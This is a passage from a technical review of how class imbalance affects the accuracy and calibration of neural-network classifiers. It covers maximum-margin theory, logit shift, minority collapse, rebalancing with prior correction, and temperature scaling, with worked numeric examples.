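In the half-undersampled CIFAR-100 experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the small classes had the larger confidence gap even though the network was less confident about them. Its mean confidence was 18.1 percentage points lower on the small classes than on the large ones, but its accuracy was 44.5 points lower.

Having few examples of a class may therefore not raise a network's confidence in that class. Accuracy may just fall further than confidence does. This affects the remedy, because lowering the score for "otter" would help if the network scores otters too high, but would make things worse if it scores real otters too low and calls them dogs.

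A network's confidence on otter photographs can't settle the question, because it is often confidence in the label "dog". Tracking the logit for "otter", first on the training photographs and then on new ones, is more informative. Several theories predict how that logit behaves when otters are rare.

### A maximum-margin classifier with one rare class

The most detailed of these is in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. It assumes two classes, each normally distributed around its own centre with equal spread in every direction. The theory describes what happens when the number of training examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ are both large and their ratio is fixed. A linear classifier gives each example a single logit, which is positive if it predicts the rare class and negative if it predicts the common one. The last layer of a neural network works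 in much the same way, using features supplied by the earlier layers.

When there are many features relative to examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly. Many boundaries do this, and the theory concerns the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That distance is called the margin. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if training on separable data goes on long enough.

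Let $m$ be an example's logit in favour of its true class, so that a negative $m$ means a mistake. For a new example,

$$m_{\text{new}} = \rho\|\mu\| + y\beta_0 + G$$

and for a training example,

$$m_{\text{train}} = \max\{\kappa,\ \rho\|\mu\| + y\beta_0 + G\}$$

Here $\|\mu\|$ is the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between the clouds, and $\rho$ measures how well the learned direction agrees with the true one (1 is perfect agreement). The label $y$ is +1 for the rare class and −1 for the common one. The intercept $\beta_0$ is negative, which favours the common class. $G$ is a standard normal random variable, and $\kappa$ is the margin.

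The two formulas differ only in the maximum. Suppose the margin is 0.9. An otter in the training set whose logit would have been 0.3 or −0.5 ends up at exactly 0.9. An otter in the test set with a logit of −0.5 stays there, and the classifier labels it a dog. The maximum therefore concentrates training logits at the margin but leaves the spread of test logits unchanged.

### The shared overfitting budget

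The classifier pushes a training example up to the margin by tilting its weights towards that example's accidental features, such as the particular log an otter is sitting on. The weights have a fixed length, so tilting them towards accidents turns them away from the direction that really separates the classes. This limits the total amount of pushing:

$$\text{average squared push} = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{d}{n}$$

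The average includes all training examples, even those that need no push. More features per example and a lower $\rho$ both allow more pushing, but a lower $\rho$ makes the classifier worse on new data.

Both classes share this budget, and pushing the rare class uses less of it because it has fewer examples. If 15% of the examples are otters, pushing every otter by one unit uses 0.15 of the budget, while pushing every dog by one unit uses 0.85. The classifier can get a wider margin by moving the boundary towards the otters, so that the otters need a large push and the dogs only a small one.

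The boundary stops moving when the pushes add up to the same total in both classes. Beyond that point, pushing otters further would add more loss than it would remove on dogs. With 5.7 dogs for every otter, the average otter therefore moves 5.7 times as far as the average dog.

New otters get no push, but they still face a boundary that has moved towards them. The error rates on new examples are

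$$\text{Err}_{\text{rare}} = \Phi(-\rho\|\mu\| - \beta_0), \qquad \text{Err}_{\text{common}} = \Phi(-\rho\|\mu\| + \beta_0)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the signal term $\rho\|\mu\|$ is 1.2 and the intercept is −0.8, the classifier misclassifies $\Phi(-0.4)$, or 34%, of the rare class and $\Phi(-2.0)$, or 2%, of the common one. With an intercept of zero, both error rates would be 12%.

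The paper illustrates the theory with a simulation of 10,000 examples with 4,000 features, a rare class making up 15% of the examples, and a distance $\|\mu\|$ of 1.75. The logits behaved as predicted, and more than half of the rare class's training examples ended up at the margin. Solving the theory's equations for the same settings gives a signal term of 1.27, an intercept of −0.60 and the following values.

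| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples | 15% | 85% |
| Training examples pushed up to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Average push | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Error on training examples | 0% | 0% |
| Error on new examples | 25% | 3% |
| Error of an ideal classifier on new examples | 10% | 1% |

The ideal classifier in the last row knows the true centres of the clouds and the class shares. It also makes more mistakes on the rare class, because a borderline case is more likely to belong to the common class. Overfitting multiplies both error rates by about 2.5, which adds 15 percentage points for the rare class and 2 for the common one. If each class had 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, the equations would give an error of about 10% for both.

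### From logits to confidence

The theory fixes the length of the weights at 1, so it leaves open how confident the classifier is. In ordinary training on separable data, the weights keep growing and stretch all the logits by the same factor. For the settings above, one can calculate how much stretching would be justified. If a new example has an unstretched logit of $f$, and the test data have the same class shares as the training data, the true log-odds of the rare class are

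$$2\rho\|\mu\|(f - \beta_0) + \ln\frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 2.53f - 0.23$$

A stretch of about 2.5 would therefore make the classifier nearly calibrated. Because of the leftover −0.23, examples exactly on the boundary, which the classifier gives a 50% chance of belonging to the rare class, belong to it 44% of the time.

Suppose training has gone on too long and the stretch is 5. The classifier then performs as follows on new data.

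| Test data | Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any class shares | Truly rare | 0.914 | 0.749 | +0.17 |
| Any class shares | Truly common | 0.978 | 0.969 | +0.01 |
| 15% rare | Labelled rare | 0.907 | 0.808 | +0.10 |
| 15% rare | Labelled common | 0.979 | 0.956 | +0.02 |
| 50% rare | Labelled rare | 0.928 | 0.960 | −0.03 |
| 50% rare | Labelled common | 0.958 | 0.794 | +0.16 |

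The first two rows look like a milder version of the CIFAR-100 result. Confidence is somewhat lower for examples whose true class is rare, and accuracy is much lower. But the classifier has scaled up all logits equally, not just those of rare-class examples. This harms the rare class more because more of its examples lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

The middle rows may help explain the curves of Xenopoulos and colleagues, whose network gave rare classes too much probability on test data with the same class shares as the training data. The class shares also match in these rows, and the classifier is more overconfident when it predicts the rare class than when it predicts the common one. On a balanced test set, the same classifier is overconfident when it predicts the common class and slightly underconfident when it predicts the rare one. However, the stretch of 5 is arbitrary,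 and a network with ten classes may behave differently.

### Tests on cells, photographs and film reviews

Real features don't form perfectly round clouds. The paper therefore also tests the prediction about logits on three real datasets, each with two classes.

| Data | Features | Training examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in two kinds of immune cell | 2,000 | 953 | About 190 |
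| Photographs of dogs and deer from CIFAR-10 | 512 | 555 | About 55 |
| Positive and negative film reviews from IMDb | 768 | 6,377 | About 130 |

The photograph features came from a pretrained ResNet-18, and the review features came from BERT, a pretrained language network. In both cases, only the last layer was trained on the imbalanced data. The training logits in all three datasets roughly followed normal curves cut off at the margin, and the test logits followed the same curves without the cut. Accuracy on new examples was again lower for the rare class.

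These tests support the theory's description of the last layer, but they can't show how scarcity affects the features, because the features were held fixed. The results also match the theory only in shape, judging from plots.

If no boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the theory predicts a milder distortion, in which training still raises the low logits more than the high ones but doesn't pile them up at a single value. For more than two classes, the paper has only a conjecture, supported by a similar cut-off in the logits from a simulation and from photographs in three CIFAR-10 classes with 500, 223 and 100 training images.

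### Noise from the common classes

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, show how examples of a common class can hurt performance on a rare one even when the number of rare examples stays the same. Their model also uses maximum-margin classifiers and normally distributed clouds, but with far more features than training examples. In their approximation, every training example lies exactly at the margin, whatever its class.

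The resulting classifier adds up the feature vectors of all the training otters, subtracts the sum for all the training dogs, and checks how closely a new photograph matches the result. A new otter shares some true otter features with each training otter, so this part of its score grows with the number of training otters, $N_r$. But every training photograph, whether of an otter or a dog, also has accidental features that match the new one more or less by chance. The typical combined size of these chance matches grows with the square root of $N_r + N_c$, where $N_c$ is the number of training dogs.

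If the classifier has no intercept, the approximate error on new otters is

$$\text{Err}_{\text{rare}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{s\,N_r}{\sqrt{N_r + N_c}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the true otter features. With $s = 1$ and ten training otters, the formula gives these errors.

| Training otters | Training dogs | Error on new otters | Error on new dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
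| 10 | 100 | 17% | Near 0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 38% | Near 0% |

Adding dog examples to the training set makes the classifier worse at recognising otters. With enough dog examples, its error on otters approaches 50%, the same as guessing. Removing some dog examples would lower the error again.

An intercept increases the error on the rare class, because training shifts it toward the larger class by an amount that depends on the difference in class size. In this model, the true features weaken relative to the intercept as the number of features grows, and in the limit the classifier labels every new otter as a dog. In the shared-budget theory, the true features stay strong enough to prevent this, so the intercept raises the rare-class error but not to 100%.

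Mor and Carmon don't examine calibration, but their model implies that examples of rare classes have lower logits on new data. In training, otters and dogs all have the same margin, so the classifier is equally confident about both. On new photographs, the chance matches vary equally widely for both animals, but with 1,000 dogs and ten otters, the average logit in favour of the true class is a hundredth as large for otters as for dogs. Many otters therefore have logits near zero, where confidence is low, and many others are classified as dogs.

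The model did well on simulated data with 100,000 features. Mor and Carmon also tested features from CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with text, on a version of CIFAR-10 with between 5 and 500 training images per class. Ordinary maximum-margin training again did badly on the worst class, particularly with an intercept. When they fine-tuned the whole CLIP network instead of keeping its features fixed, only some of the model's predictions about corrections for imbalance held up.

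### Logit shift in medical images

Networks that learn their own features can overfit a rare class in more ways. Some of the clearest early evidence comes from medical image segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel of a scan, because a tumour may cover very few of those pixels. In *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation*, Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2021) trained two kinds of network on four datasets of tumours, strokes and organs. On average, background pixels outnumbered those of the structure of interest by between 123 to 1 (kidneys) and 6,737 to 1 (kidney tumours). *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance* (2019), an earlier paper by the team, first described this overfitting for brain tumours.

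They trained each network on different amounts of data and compared its logits on training scans and new scans. With less data, three things happened:

- On training scans, the logits of the rare pixels moved further from the decision boundary, so the network became more confident about them.
- On new scans, the logits of the rare pixels moved towards the boundary, and some crossed it.
- The logits of background pixels hardly differed between training scans and new ones.

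Li and colleagues use the term "logit shift" for the difference between the rare pixels' logits in training and in testing. Among kidney, kidney tumour and background pixels, the tumour pixels were the rarest and their logits shifted the most.

Their explanation is that a network can memorise the few tumours in its training data by devoting some of its filters, which detect patterns, to the details of each one. A new tumour matches these filters only partly, so its logit is lower. Background is too varied to memorise this way, so the network has to learn more general filters for it.

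This is more convincing because the networks in each experiment saw image patches centred on each class equally often. That reduced the direct bias towards the background from its larger share of pixels, though patches centred on a tumour still contain some background. The sampling repeated the same few tumours more often, without making them more varied.

As the training data shrank, the networks found fewer of the tumour pixels, but the share of their "tumour" labels that were correct stayed roughly the same. The logits of new tumour pixels also fell, so confidence in the "tumour" labels probably didn't rise much, if at all. This is an inference from the logits, because Li and colleagues didn't measure confidence.

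### Feature deviation

Image classifiers show a similar mismatch in the features that the last layer receives. Training moves the features of a rare class to one region, but the features of new images from that class often don't reach it. Researchers call this feature deviation, and Mor and Carmon trace the idea to work from 2020.

A year later, Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, looked for the cause in how training progresses. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT with 5,000 images of the most common class and 50 of the rarest. Early in training, the network assigned most of the rare training images to common classes. It fitted them almost perfectly only near the end.

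Because of this early neglect, training pushes harder on the features of the rare class. With two classes, training moves an example's features with a force proportional to one minus the probability of the true class, so an otter with a probability of 0.1 for "otter" gets nine times the force of a dog with 0.9 for "dog". Ye and colleagues argue that this strong force moves the features of the training otters further than necessary, using details that new otters don't share.

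To see the deviation directly, they trained a network with two features on four classes, two with 5,000 images each and two with 50. Plots of the features showed a clear mismatch between those of training and test images. They then weakened the features of the common classes during training by mixing in features of other images, which stopped the network from fitting those classes first. The mismatch shrank and accuracy improved. This supports their explanation, although the mixing could also have helped by making memorisation harder.

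More recent work finds the same order of events outside image recognition. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets. On most of them, accuracy on training examples from the rarer class fell to zero early on, while accuracy on those from the common class reached at least 99% within three passes through the data. The networks later learned the rarer class's training examples almost perfectly but did worse on new examples from that class.

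One exception had 110 common examples for every rare one, but its classes were far apart, and the network learned both equally quickly. Another had a ratio of 111 to 1 but more than 1,290 rare examples, and the network didn't neglect them early in training either. By contrast, the network did neglect the rare class early on in a dataset with a ratio of only 36 to 1 but just seven rare examples. This fits Allison's argument that the number of rare cases matters more than their share. But Mustapha and colleagues held back only 20% of each dataset for testing, which leaves one or two of the seven rare examples, so the test accuracy in that case means very little.

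### Minority collapse

A network with several rare classes may also lose the ability to tell them apart. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified network that keeps the last layer and lets each training example's features take any value, as long as their average size stays below a limit. The last layer has one weight vector for each class, and a class's logit measures how well the features match that vector.

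Fang and colleagues found that the vectors of the rare classes move closer together as the imbalance grows. Above a certain ratio between the class sizes, the vectors become identical, which they call minority collapse. The network then gives every rare class the same probability, whatever the input. This collapse happens because common examples make up almost all of the training loss, so separating the common classes well lowers the loss more than separating the rare ones. Limits on the size of the weights and features prevent the network from doing both well.

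Experiments with two standard networks, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing confirmed that this can happen in practice. Collapse set in at a lower ratio when fewer of the ten classes were rare. Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights smaller, also lowered the ratio. In one test, Fang and colleagues kept five or six images of each rare class and varied the number of images of the common ones. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse when the common classes were 1,000 times as large, even though the number of rare images hadn't changed.

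Minority collapse doesn't lead to confident predictions of rare classes. If three rare classes always share the same probability, none of them can have more than one third. A network that narrowed an image down to these three classes would give each a probability of one third. If the classes were equally common, its prediction would be right about one third of the time, so it would be well calibrated. The network could still be overconfident when it mislabels images of rare classes as common ones.

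Collapse can't explain the half-undersampled CIFAR-100 result. If all 50 small classes had collapsed, the network couldn't have distinguished among them, and its accuracy on their images would have been at most 2%, but it was almost 40%. A ratio of ten to one was evidently too small to cause collapse, although the vectors of the small classes may already have moved closer together.

### Telling the explanations apart

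All four accounts predict lower accuracy on rare classes, so accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. They differ more in what they imply about training examples.

| Explanation | Rare-class logits in training | Rare-class logits on new examples | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared overfitting budget | Many raised to the margin | Lower than in training | Training logits pile up at one value, more so for the rare class |
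| Noise from common classes | At the same margin as the common class | Close to zero on average | Adding common examples hurts the rare class, which the network still fits perfectly in training |
| Feature deviation and logit shift | Further from the boundary than necessary | Lower than in training | Features differ between training and new examples, mainly for rare classes |
| Minority collapse | The same for all rare classes | The same for all rare classes | Weight vectors of rare classes coincide, and training errors remain |

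Several of these may occur together. The first two describe how the last layer uses its features, while feature deviation concerns the features themselves, so a network could easily suffer from both. Minority collapse is easier to rule out. The networks of Ye and colleagues and of Mustapha and colleagues fitted nearly all of their rare training examples, which a fully collapsed network with several rare classes can't do. (With only one rare class, as in Mustapha and colleagues' datasets, there is nothing to collapse.)

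Fang and colleagues' experiment with five or six images per rare class doesn't show whether collapse or noise makes the rare classes harder to recognise, because adding images of common classes would have that effect under both explanations. Telling them apart would also require the accuracy on the rare training images. If it stayed at 100% while test accuracy fell, noise would be the better explanation.

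None of the four accounts predicts that scarcity raises the logits of new rare-class examples. Any high rare-class logits they predict are on the training examples. This favours the view that scarcity mainly lowers accuracy, while the general stretching of logits keeps confidence from falling with it. But new otters account for only some predictions of "otter", because the network also mistakes some dogs for otters. Memorised otter details could give a few of those dogs a high otter logit, and none of these studies reports how often that happens.

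A direct test would train the same network on 50, 100 and 500 otter photographs while keeping the other classes and the number of weight updates fixed. It would measure confidence and accuracy separately for the photographs the network labels "otter", on a test set with fixed class proportions. If scarcity raises confidence, confidence in the "otter" labels should rise as the number of training otters falls, and rise more than confidence in other labels. Li and colleagues came close to this design in their segmentation experiments, but they reduced the number of whole scans, which left less background as well as less tumour.

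## How rebalancing the training data changes rare-class probabilities

Rebalancing the training data can also make a network give rare classes too much probability. It makes these classes count for more in training so that the network misses fewer examples of them, and it usually raises their probabilities too. If the classes are still rare in the data the network later classifies, the raised probabilities are too high. This can easily be mistaken for overconfidence caused by having few training examples.

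### Five ways to rebalance

Suppose a training set has 900 photographs of dogs and 100 of otters. There are at least five ways to make the otters count for more:

- Oversampling shows the network each otter nine times as often as each dog. A variant called SMOTE creates new rare examples by interpolating between existing ones.
- Undersampling removes 800 of the dogs, along with whatever the network could have learned from them.
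- Loss weighting multiplies the loss on every otter by nine.
- Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's training share to its logit during training and leaves it out afterwards. The network has to make up for the lower number added to "otter" by producing a higher logit. One can also train in the ordinary way and subtract the logarithms at the end.
- Margin rebalancing requires rare training examples to lie further from the decision boundary than common ones.

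With any of the first four methods, a network that minimised the rebalanced loss exactly would give the probabilities that are correct when dogs and otters are equally common. It would give the blurry brown animal from earlier, which is equally typical of both, an otter probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

Networks that fit their training data perfectly may miss this target. The boundary of a maximum-margin classifier depends only on the nearest training examples, so copying an otter example or giving it more weight does not move the boundary. Margin rebalancing does move the boundary, and *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* proves that this method changes only the intercept, not the direction of the weights.

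In the paper's simulation with 15% rare examples, the best margin for the rare class, according to the theory's equations, is about 4.4 times that of the common class. Using these margins moves the intercept from −0.60 to zero. The rare class's error falls from 25% to 10%, while the common class's rises from 3% to 10%. If the rare class still makes up 15% of new cases, the overall error rises from about 6% to 10%.

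### Correcting for the true class shares

Anyone who knows how common each class really is can undo rebalancing's effect on the probabilities. In balanced data, the ratio of class shares in Bayes' theorem is 1, so the network's odds of "otter" against "dog" equal the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the photograph is if the animal is an otter than if it is a dog.

Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, uses this ratio to adapt networks to new class shares. One of his examples is a diagnostic system that developers train at a specialist hospital, where referrals make a disease common, and then use in primary care, where it is much rarer. The likelihood ratio still holds there, and only the class shares need replacing:

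$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{bal}}}{1-p_{\text{bal}}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $p_{\text{bal}}$ is the rare-class probability from the network trained on balanced data, $\pi$ is the class's share of the new cases, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the corrected probability. Suppose the network gives a patient a 0.80 probability of having a disease, which is odds of 4. If 10% of the new patients have the disease, multiplying these odds by 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, gives corrected odds of 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31.

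| Probability learned at 50:50 | Corrected, disease in 10% of patients | Corrected, disease in 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Without the correction, the network is overconfident when it predicts the disease and underconfident when it predicts its absence. In the first row, it gives "absent" a probability of 0.80, but the correct value is 0.97 if 10% of patients have the disease. If the two classes were not equally common in the training data, the correction also requires dividing by the training odds. For logistic regression, the correction is the same as King and Zeng's adjustment to the constant.

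The correction can preserve the benefits of rebalancing. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should test everyone with a corrected probability above 0.10. These are the same patients to whom the balanced network gave a probability above 0.50, so the decisions stay the same, but the corrected probabilities now match how often patients have the disease.

The formula corrects only for the class shares. Suppose the network has memorised its training data and gives 0.80 where 0.65 would be right on balanced data. The correction turns 0.80 into 0.31, while the true probability is 0.17. The formula also requires a good estimate of $\pi$. Alsulaimawi's method estimates $\pi$ from the network's own confident predictions on new cases. This needs no labels, but the estimate could be wrong if those predictions are biased.

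### Resampling and overestimated risks

The formula predicts that resampling should badly distort probabilities when the imbalance is large. Xenopoulos and colleagues saw this in artificial data with ten classes, one of which made up 90% of the examples. They resampled the training data until all classes were equally common and left the test data unchanged. Whether they oversampled or undersampled, the network was severely underconfident about the largest class and severely overconfident about the other nine.

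They show this only as curves, but the expected effect of the class shares can be calculated. The largest class was 81 times as common as each of the others. Suppose a network trained perfectly on balanced data gave a rare class a probability of 0.80 and the largest class the remaining 0.20. At the original class shares, the rare class would be correct less than 5% of the time.

The change in class shares may be only part of the explanation. Undersampling pushed the probabilities of the largest class towards 0, as the formula predicts, but oversampling pushed them towards 1. Perhaps the network memorised the repeated rare examples, recognised few new ones, and gave most other cases a high probability of belonging to the largest class. If the training half had 5,000 examples, undersampling would leave only about 560, and such a small training set can itself cause overconfidence.

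Doctors often use a model's probabilities directly as estimates of risk. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) argues against rebalancing the training data for this use, with an example and simulations that use logistic regression.

*Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths within 30 days of heart surgery, reviews other studies in which correcting for class imbalance inflated predicted risk. It reports that Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that common corrections made logistic regression overestimate risk without improving how it ranked patients by risk. It also reports that Welvaars and colleagues found that resampling seemed to help some machine learning algorithms tell patients apart, but often produced models that predicted too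 many events.

In logistic regression, rebalancing barely changes how patients are ranked by risk. This makes sense if it mainly raises the constant, because every patient's logit then goes up by the same amount. But the estimated risks change a great deal. Suppose 3% of patients die after an operation. A model trained on balanced data would estimate a risk of 50% for a patient whose true risk is 3%, and 78% for one whose true risk is 10%.

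If the goal is only to catch more of the deaths, one can lower the decision threshold instead of rebalancing the training data. According to the literature review in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, this sometimes achieves similar gains without harming calibration. McDowell and colleagues' results with TabPFN also show that a better threshold can help a lot.

### How much of the inflation in simulations comes from moving the boundary?

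*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* simulated calibration using maximum-margin classifiers trained on 1,000 examples with 500 features and a distance $\|\mu\|$ of 1. It then applied margin rebalancing, which placed the boundary so that both classes had the same error rate. The rarer the rare class, the further its predicted probabilities exceeded its actual frequency. Moving the boundary this way raises the rare class's probabilities whether or not the classifier has overfitted, so the simulations don't show that overfitting caused the excess.

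The paper doesn't separate the two effects, but its equations make it possible. After rebalancing, the intercept is zero. If a new example has a logit of $f$, the classifier's log-odds for the rare class are simply $f$, and the earlier formula for the true log-odds becomes

$$2\rho\|\mu\|f + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the rare class's share of both the training data and the new data, and $\rho$ measures how well the learned direction agrees with the true one. At a logit of zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the true one is $\pi$. With a rare class of 10%, the classifier is therefore too high by 0.4 at this point. The change in class shares explains all of that, because the prior correction would turn 0.5 into exactly 0.1.

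At other logits, the answer depends on $\rho$. Solving the theory's equations for the paper's settings gives the following values for examples with a predicted probability of 0.80.

| Share of the rare class | Predicted probability | After the prior correction | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

By this calculation, the change in class shares accounts for all of the inflation, and the corrected probabilities are, if anything, slightly too low. (In the last row, the formula for the best margin ratio gives a negative number, so one would have to set the intercept directly.)

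The simulations are therefore weak evidence that scarcity itself inflates the probabilities of rare classes. They aren't evidence against it either, because they leave out how ordinary training stretches the logits, which would add overconfidence that the prior correction can't remove. The paper also found the trend in film reviews, where one can't calculate the true probabilities.

Rebalancing can't explain all the evidence that networks are overconfident about rare classes. Xenopoulos and colleagues' network gave those classes too much probability before any resampling, and Zhao and colleagues trained on their half-undersampled version of CIFAR-100 without rebalancing.

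### Rebalanced networks on balanced test sets

If the test set is balanced, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is 1 and the balanced network's probabilities need no correction, so rebalancing should improve calibration. Because the usual long-tailed benchmarks have balanced test sets, a method can look well calibrated on them and still overestimate the probability of rare classes when it is used on imbalanced data.

*Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods on the standard test sets of the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In training, three classes had 90% of the images, and the other 7 classes (97 in CIFAR-100) shared the remaining 10%.

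Odd-k-out learning (OKO) trains a network on small sets of images instead of single ones. In the tested version, each set has two images of one class and one image of another, and every class is equally likely to be chosen. The network produces logits for each image, and the training program adds them up and applies the softmax to the sum. The loss is low if the class with two images gets a high probability. After training, the network classifies single images as usual.

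OKO makes a network less certain about kinds of image that it has seldom seen. If nearly all photographs of dogs and otters were too blurred to tell apart and a tiny share were clear, an ordinary network would become almost certain about the clear ones. OKO instead trains the network on sets of three images to name the class that two of them share. A clear otter almost always appears with two blurred photographs, and it is equally likely to be any of the three images. Otter is therefore the correct answer only two-thirds of the time, and Muttenthaler and colleagues prove that the network's probability for "otter" approaches two-thirds. This is underconfidence if clear photographs really are always easy to classify, though the researchers note that it may still be desirable where safety matters.

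The OKO paper plots expected calibration error (ECE) without listing the values. On the imbalanced versions of the datasets, OKO had the lowest ECE for MNIST, and for the others its ECE was equal to or slightly higher than that of label smoothing. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the rest, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest training loss.

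They do report a related measure, the gap between a network's average loss on the test set and the average loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. The gap is zero for a calibrated network. The table shows the gap's absolute size after imbalanced training, averaged over several training-set sizes.

| Training method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
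| Ordinary | 0.723 | 1.075 | 1.845 | 2.638 |
| Loss weighting | 0.558 | 0.758 | 0.366 | 0.189 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.709 | 1.275 | 1.438 | 6.362 |
| Balanced sampling and label smoothing | 0.380 | 0.114 | 0.471 | 1.141 |
| OKO | 0.094 | 0.334 | 0.498 | 1.164 |

Balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often, didn't reliably improve calibration. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 2.7% to 13.7% but more than doubled the calibration gap, to 6.362. A gap this large must come from overconfidence, because with 100 classes a network that is underconfident on average can't have a gap above 4.6.

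Memorisation is a likely cause of overconfidence under balanced sampling. This method removes the mismatch in class shares, but it repeats each rare CIFAR-100 image almost ten times as often as ordinary sampling does, without adding new ones, which makes the few rare images easier to memorise. Label smoothing counteracts the resulting certainty, and combining the two methods did much better than balanced sampling alone on every dataset.

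Zhong and colleagues also smooth labels, more strongly for larger classes, and combine this with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels.

Loss weighting had the smallest gap on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy there was only 5.2%, so the small gap means little.

A more recent comparison has the same problem. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, Sarkar (2026) trained a small network on artificial data with ten classes, the largest 30 times as large as the smallest, and tested it on balanced data. Sarkar averaged the figures over five runs.

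| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 0.042 | 0.898 |
| Logit adjustment | 62.9% | 0.051 | 0.517 |
| Loss weighting | 62.8% | 0.058 | 0.514 |
| Margin loss (LDAM) | 61.3% | 0.376 | 0.719 |

The network trained with the ordinary loss has the lowest ECE in the table, but only because it learned almost nothing. Its Brier score of 0.898 is barely better than the 0.900 it would get by giving every class a probability of 0.1.

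This may have happened because Sarkar kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on balanced validation data. As a network learns that some classes are common, its loss on balanced data can rise above that of random guessing, so he may have kept a version from near the start of training. A fairer comparison would be to train the ordinary network fully and then correct its probabilities for the balanced test set.

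Of the three methods that reached a useful accuracy, logit adjustment and loss weighting were fairly well calibrated, but Cao and colleagues' margin loss was not. Sarkar doesn't report whether the margin loss was overconfident or underconfident, but its Brier score fits underconfidence better, with a mean confidence of about 0.24 at an accuracy of 61%. A method can therefore correct the bias towards common classes and still get the overall level of confidence badly wrong.

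Neither Sarkar nor Muttenthaler and colleagues report calibration for each class, so even logit adjustment, despite its low ECE, could be overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others.

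## Can one temperature serve common and rare classes?

Temperature scaling can lower a network's confidence in all its predictions or raise it in all of them. It therefore can't fix both errors in a network that is too confident when it predicts a common class and not confident enough when it predicts a rare one.

### Temperature scaling on large and small classes

When Zhao and colleagues kept 5% of the training images for half the CIFAR-100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the ECE for predictions of large classes but raised it for predictions of small ones. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where five classes kept 6% of their images. A mismatch between validation and test data can't explain this, because both sets were balanced.

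This is probably because the predictions of small classes were less overconfident to begin with. The otter network behaves the same way. On the balanced set of 100 dogs and 100 otters, its NLL is lowest at a temperature of about 1.15.

| Network's label | Accuracy | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.82 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
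| Otter | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.16 | −0.18 |

The "dog" labels are overconfident and outnumber the "otter" labels, so fitting one temperature to both gives a value above 1. This lowers the confidence of the "otter" labels, which was already too low.

Chance may account for part of the increase on CIFAR-100, because temperature scaling can spread a small class's few predictions over more bins. If a perfectly calibrated network predicts a class 30 times, always with confidence 0.95, the ECE averages about 0.03. If the predictions are spread over ten bins with three in each, it averages about 0.2. But this effect is much weaker on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, and calibration still got worse for the small classes there.

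One temperature works well when a network errs in the same direction on every class. The three networks that Albzour and Lam trained on cervical cell images are probably an example. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE by 85% to 95%. The best of them was underconfident and almost always right, so it probably should have been more confident on most classes. But each test set contained only about 15 images of the rarest class, so the overall ECE would hardly change if that class were an exception.

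### Errors that cancel out

An overall ECE can hide the harm to rare classes. Zhao and colleagues noticed this when using one temperature for all classes sometimes gave a lower ECE than using a separate temperature for each class. They explain it with an example of two equally common classes whose predictions fall into the same bin.

| | Accuracy | Confidence with one temperature | Confidence with separate temperatures |
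|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Class 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The overall ECE is better here with one temperature than with separate temperatures, even though the error for each class is four times as large. With one temperature, the confidence is off by 0.08 for each class, but the errors have opposite signs and cancel, so the overall ECE is zero. Separate temperatures reduce the error to 0.02 for each class, but both errors are positive, so the overall ECE is 0.02.

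Zhao and colleagues therefore use two further measures. If $\text{ECE}_k$ is the ECE of the predictions of class $k$ alone, and there are $K$ classes, then

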